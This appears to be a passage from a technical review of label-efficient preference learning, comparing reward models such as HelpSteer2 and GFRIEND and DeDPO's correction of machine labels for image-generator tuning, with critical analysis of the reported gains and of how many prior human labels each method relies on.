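| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 66.5% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 66.7% |
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | 73.9% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 67.7% |
| None | 76.0% | 70.4% |

HelpSteer2 gave by far the best result on RewardBench. Its predecessor, described in *HelpSteer* (2023), had 37,120 annotated samples but only one annotator for each. Careful checking probably explains part of the improvement, but the newer dataset also contains responses from stronger and more varied models. On the older tests, HelpSteer2 gave the lowest score, and the model with no reward training did best. A small, clean dataset can therefore do very well on one kind of test without being better in general.

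The starting model matters as well. With the same HelpSteer2 labels, a 340-billion-parameter model scored 92.0%. Wang and colleagues also credit their training method, which teaches the model to predict the five ratings instead of just which response is preferred. Separate scores for verbosity and helpfulness make it easier for the model to learn that a long answer isn't necessarily a good one.

### Three thousand labels and a model that explains its choices

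GFRIEND starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and uses its ability to reason about answers. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number, whereas this one writes out its reasons and then names the better answer. After some initial training on examples of reasoning, the method works as follows:

1. For each labelled pair, the model writes several judgements without seeing the label.
2. The label shows which judgements reached the right conclusion.
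3. A perplexity score, which measures how predictable the model finds its own text, separates confident judgements from hesitant ones.
4. Every right judgement forms a pair with every wrong one, and the model trains on these pairs with a version of the DPO loss that gives more weight to confident judgements.

If a language model judges one labelled comparison five times and is right twice, pairing each right judgement with each wrong one yields six training pairs. The pairs reuse the same five lines of reasoning and still contain only one yes-or-no label of which answer people prefer, so the extra benefit comes from what the language model already knows.

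With 3,000 labels selected from a public set of 80,000, GFRIEND scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels. On two other tests, however, the ordinary reward model scored 46.7% and 44.2%, worse than guessing, while the untrained Llama model scored above 60% on both. The ordinary model's training had probably gone wrong, so the 19-point gap likely exaggerates GFRIEND's benefit.

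A better comparison is with an ordinary reward model that Dong and colleagues trained from the same Llama model on their public pool of about 849,000 pairs. It averaged 84.7% on the same four RewardBench categories. GFRIEND came within about four points of that with less than 0.5% as many pairs. That is impressive, but it falls short of Zhao and colleagues' claim that GFRIEND matches models trained on large datasets. A preference model that Dong and colleagues trained on the same pool averaged 87.1%.

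It is also unclear how much each part of GFRIEND contributes. In a test of its components, the full method scored 83.9%. It scored 66.2% without the weighted loss and 67.9% without the sampled judgements, both slightly below an ordinary reward model's 68.5%. It would be surprising if two changes that don't help separately added 15 points when combined, so this result needs repeating. Zhao and colleagues also tested only how well the models judge, not how good a policy becomes when it trains on their judgements.

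The medical experiment is closer to the situation of someone with an unusual goal and no public dataset. With 3,000 labelled pairs from one field, GFRIEND reached 83%, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward model. Learning one person's taste may take even fewer labels, since a handful of earlier judgements improved predictions in the PERSONAJUDGE experiments.

A reward model with several outputs suggests another way to do this. Someone could keep the five HelpSteer2 scores fixed and learn only how much one person cares about each:

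$$r_{\text{person}}(x,y) = w_1 s_1(x,y) + \dots + w_5 s_5(x,y)$$

If the error for a reward with d features is d/n after n labels, ignoring constants, then learning five unknown weights to an error of 0.05 takes about 100 labels. This is only an estimate, and it assumes that the five scores cover what the person cares about. Weights on verbosity and correctness, for example, would not capture a taste for puns.

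### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

The simplest way to combine human and machine labels is to put them in one dataset, but the policy then learns the machine's mistakes too. DeDPO, a direct method for image generators, uses pairs that have both kinds of label to estimate those mistakes and remove their effect. Suppose there are N pairs with machine labels ẑ, and people have also labelled n of them, with labels z. If ℓ is the DPO loss for a pair, the new loss is

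$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(\hat z) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled pairs}} \big[\ell(z) - \ell(\hat z)\big]$$

The first part treats every machine label as correct. The second measures how much the loss changes when human labels replace machine ones. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the machine's errors cancel on average, however bad the machine is. The formula is equivalent to leaving the other pairs alone and giving each human-labelled pair the target

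$$\hat z + \frac{N}{n}(z - \hat z)$$

For example, suppose the machine picks the brighter picture in 80% of pairs and people pick it in 60%. If people label 1,250 of the 5,000 pairs, N/n is 4. The average target for the brighter picture is 0.8 in the 3,750 pairs with only machine labels and 0.8 + 4 × (0.6 − 0.8) = 0 in the 1,250 pairs that people also labeled. The average across all 5,000 pairs is therefore 0.6, the same rate at which people pick the brighter picture.

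Pham and colleagues used this 25% share of human labels to tune two versions of Stable Diffusion, with Qwen labeling the remaining pairs. PickScore, the reward model for images, gave these scores:

| Labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, simply mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
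| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

DeDPO used 1,250 human labels and matched the results of training on 5,000. For SDXL, the other 3,750 human labels had added 0.27 points, and DeDPO recovered nearly all of that gain without them. In a separate test on 200 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the DeDPO model's pictures about 57% of the time and those of the model trained on 5,000 human labels about 30% of the time.

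On a second dataset, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.61 with either 1,250 or 5,000 human labels, so a method could match the 5,000-label score without any machine labels. On the first dataset, DeDPO scored 21.90 when CLIP replaced Qwen as the judge, although CLIP agreed with people no more often than chance. Labels that poor can't add much information about human taste, so something else must explain most of the improvement. It may be the size of the corrections. If the machine gives a picture a 70% chance of being preferred and a person prefers it, the target is 1.9, and the initial push on the policy is nearly three times as strong as with an ordinary label. The quality of the judge did seem to matter for SDXL, where CLIP's labels brought no improvement over 1,250 human labels alone.

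A calculation also suggests that the saving should be smaller. Suppose the goal is only to estimate an average preference, both answers are equally common, and the machine agrees with people at rate a. Under these assumptions, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{equivalent}} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{N} + 4(1-a)\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)}$$

human labels.

| Machine's agreement with people | Human labels that would be equally precise |
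|---|---|
| 50% | 710 |
| 75% | 1,250 |
| 80% | 1,470 |
| 90% | 2,270 |
| 100% | 5,000 |

At Qwen's 80%, the machine labels help about as much as 220 extra human labels would, and below 75% they do more harm than good. Training a generator is more complicated than estimating an average, and labels that express the judge's confidence could help more. But correcting the labels' bias leaves their noise, and the correction relies on only 1,250 human labels.

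Pham and colleagues also give a theorem in which the trained model's squared error is at most of order 1/N plus the fourth power of the judge's error. A judge whose probabilities are off by 0.2 on every pair would add only 0.0016 to this bound, but that is still eight times 1/N for 5,000 pairs, and more pairs won't reduce it if the judge stays the same. The bound omits constants, which may depend on the share of human labels.

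DeDPO's main practical benefit may be protection from bad labels. With the number of human labels fixed at about 1,200, simply mixing in machine labels gave a PickScore that peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 machine labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. DeDPO's score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 as the number of machine labels rose from about 3,000 to 98,000, so the extra labels made little difference.

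### Counting the labels already spent

Some methods combine DPO with a reward model. Dong and colleagues update their policy with DPO but get the labels from a reward model, while GFRIEND trains a reward model with a version of the DPO loss. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also describes a version that trains no reward model because an existing language model does that job, rating each output from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. People preferred this version's summaries 60% of the time over those from a version that trained a reward model on the same language model's labels.

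| Project | Labels for the new model | Human judgements in the parts it reuses |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Machine labels only | 3,000 to 4,000 labelled pairs per task, for comparing the judge's prompts |
| Dong and colleagues | Up to 60,000 machine-labelled pairs | 272,702 pairs behind the reward model |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3,000 labelled pairs | Those used to tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
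| Pham and colleagues | 1,250 human and 3,750 machine labels | Large public collections from which others selected the pairs |

The 272,702 pairs with human preferences make up about a third of the pool for the RLHF Workflow reward model. Of these pairs, 93,301 come from votes on Reddit comments and 179,401 from people who compared or rated model outputs. Language models labelled the rest of the pool. Wang and colleagues write that Meta reported 10 million samples for the fine-tuning and preference training of Llama 3, though Meta didn't say how many were preference labels.

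DeDPO's 1,250 labels came from a set of 5,000 pairs that other researchers had filtered from Pick-a-Pic and another human-labelled collection. That set had worked better than all of Pick-a-Pic, so a team that labelled 1,250 ordinary pairs might do worse. Pham and colleagues avoided judges trained on large preference datasets, because using one would assume that someone had already solved the shortage of labels. However, they measured the results with PickScore, which was trained on 584,000 human comparisons.

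Someone planning a budget can ignore old labels if the model trained on them is free to download and suits the task, but those labels count when comparing the label efficiency of two methods, unless both methods start with the same models and data. Direct methods benefit from old labels too. For example, a policy that starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct has already been through Meta's preference training before DPO begins.
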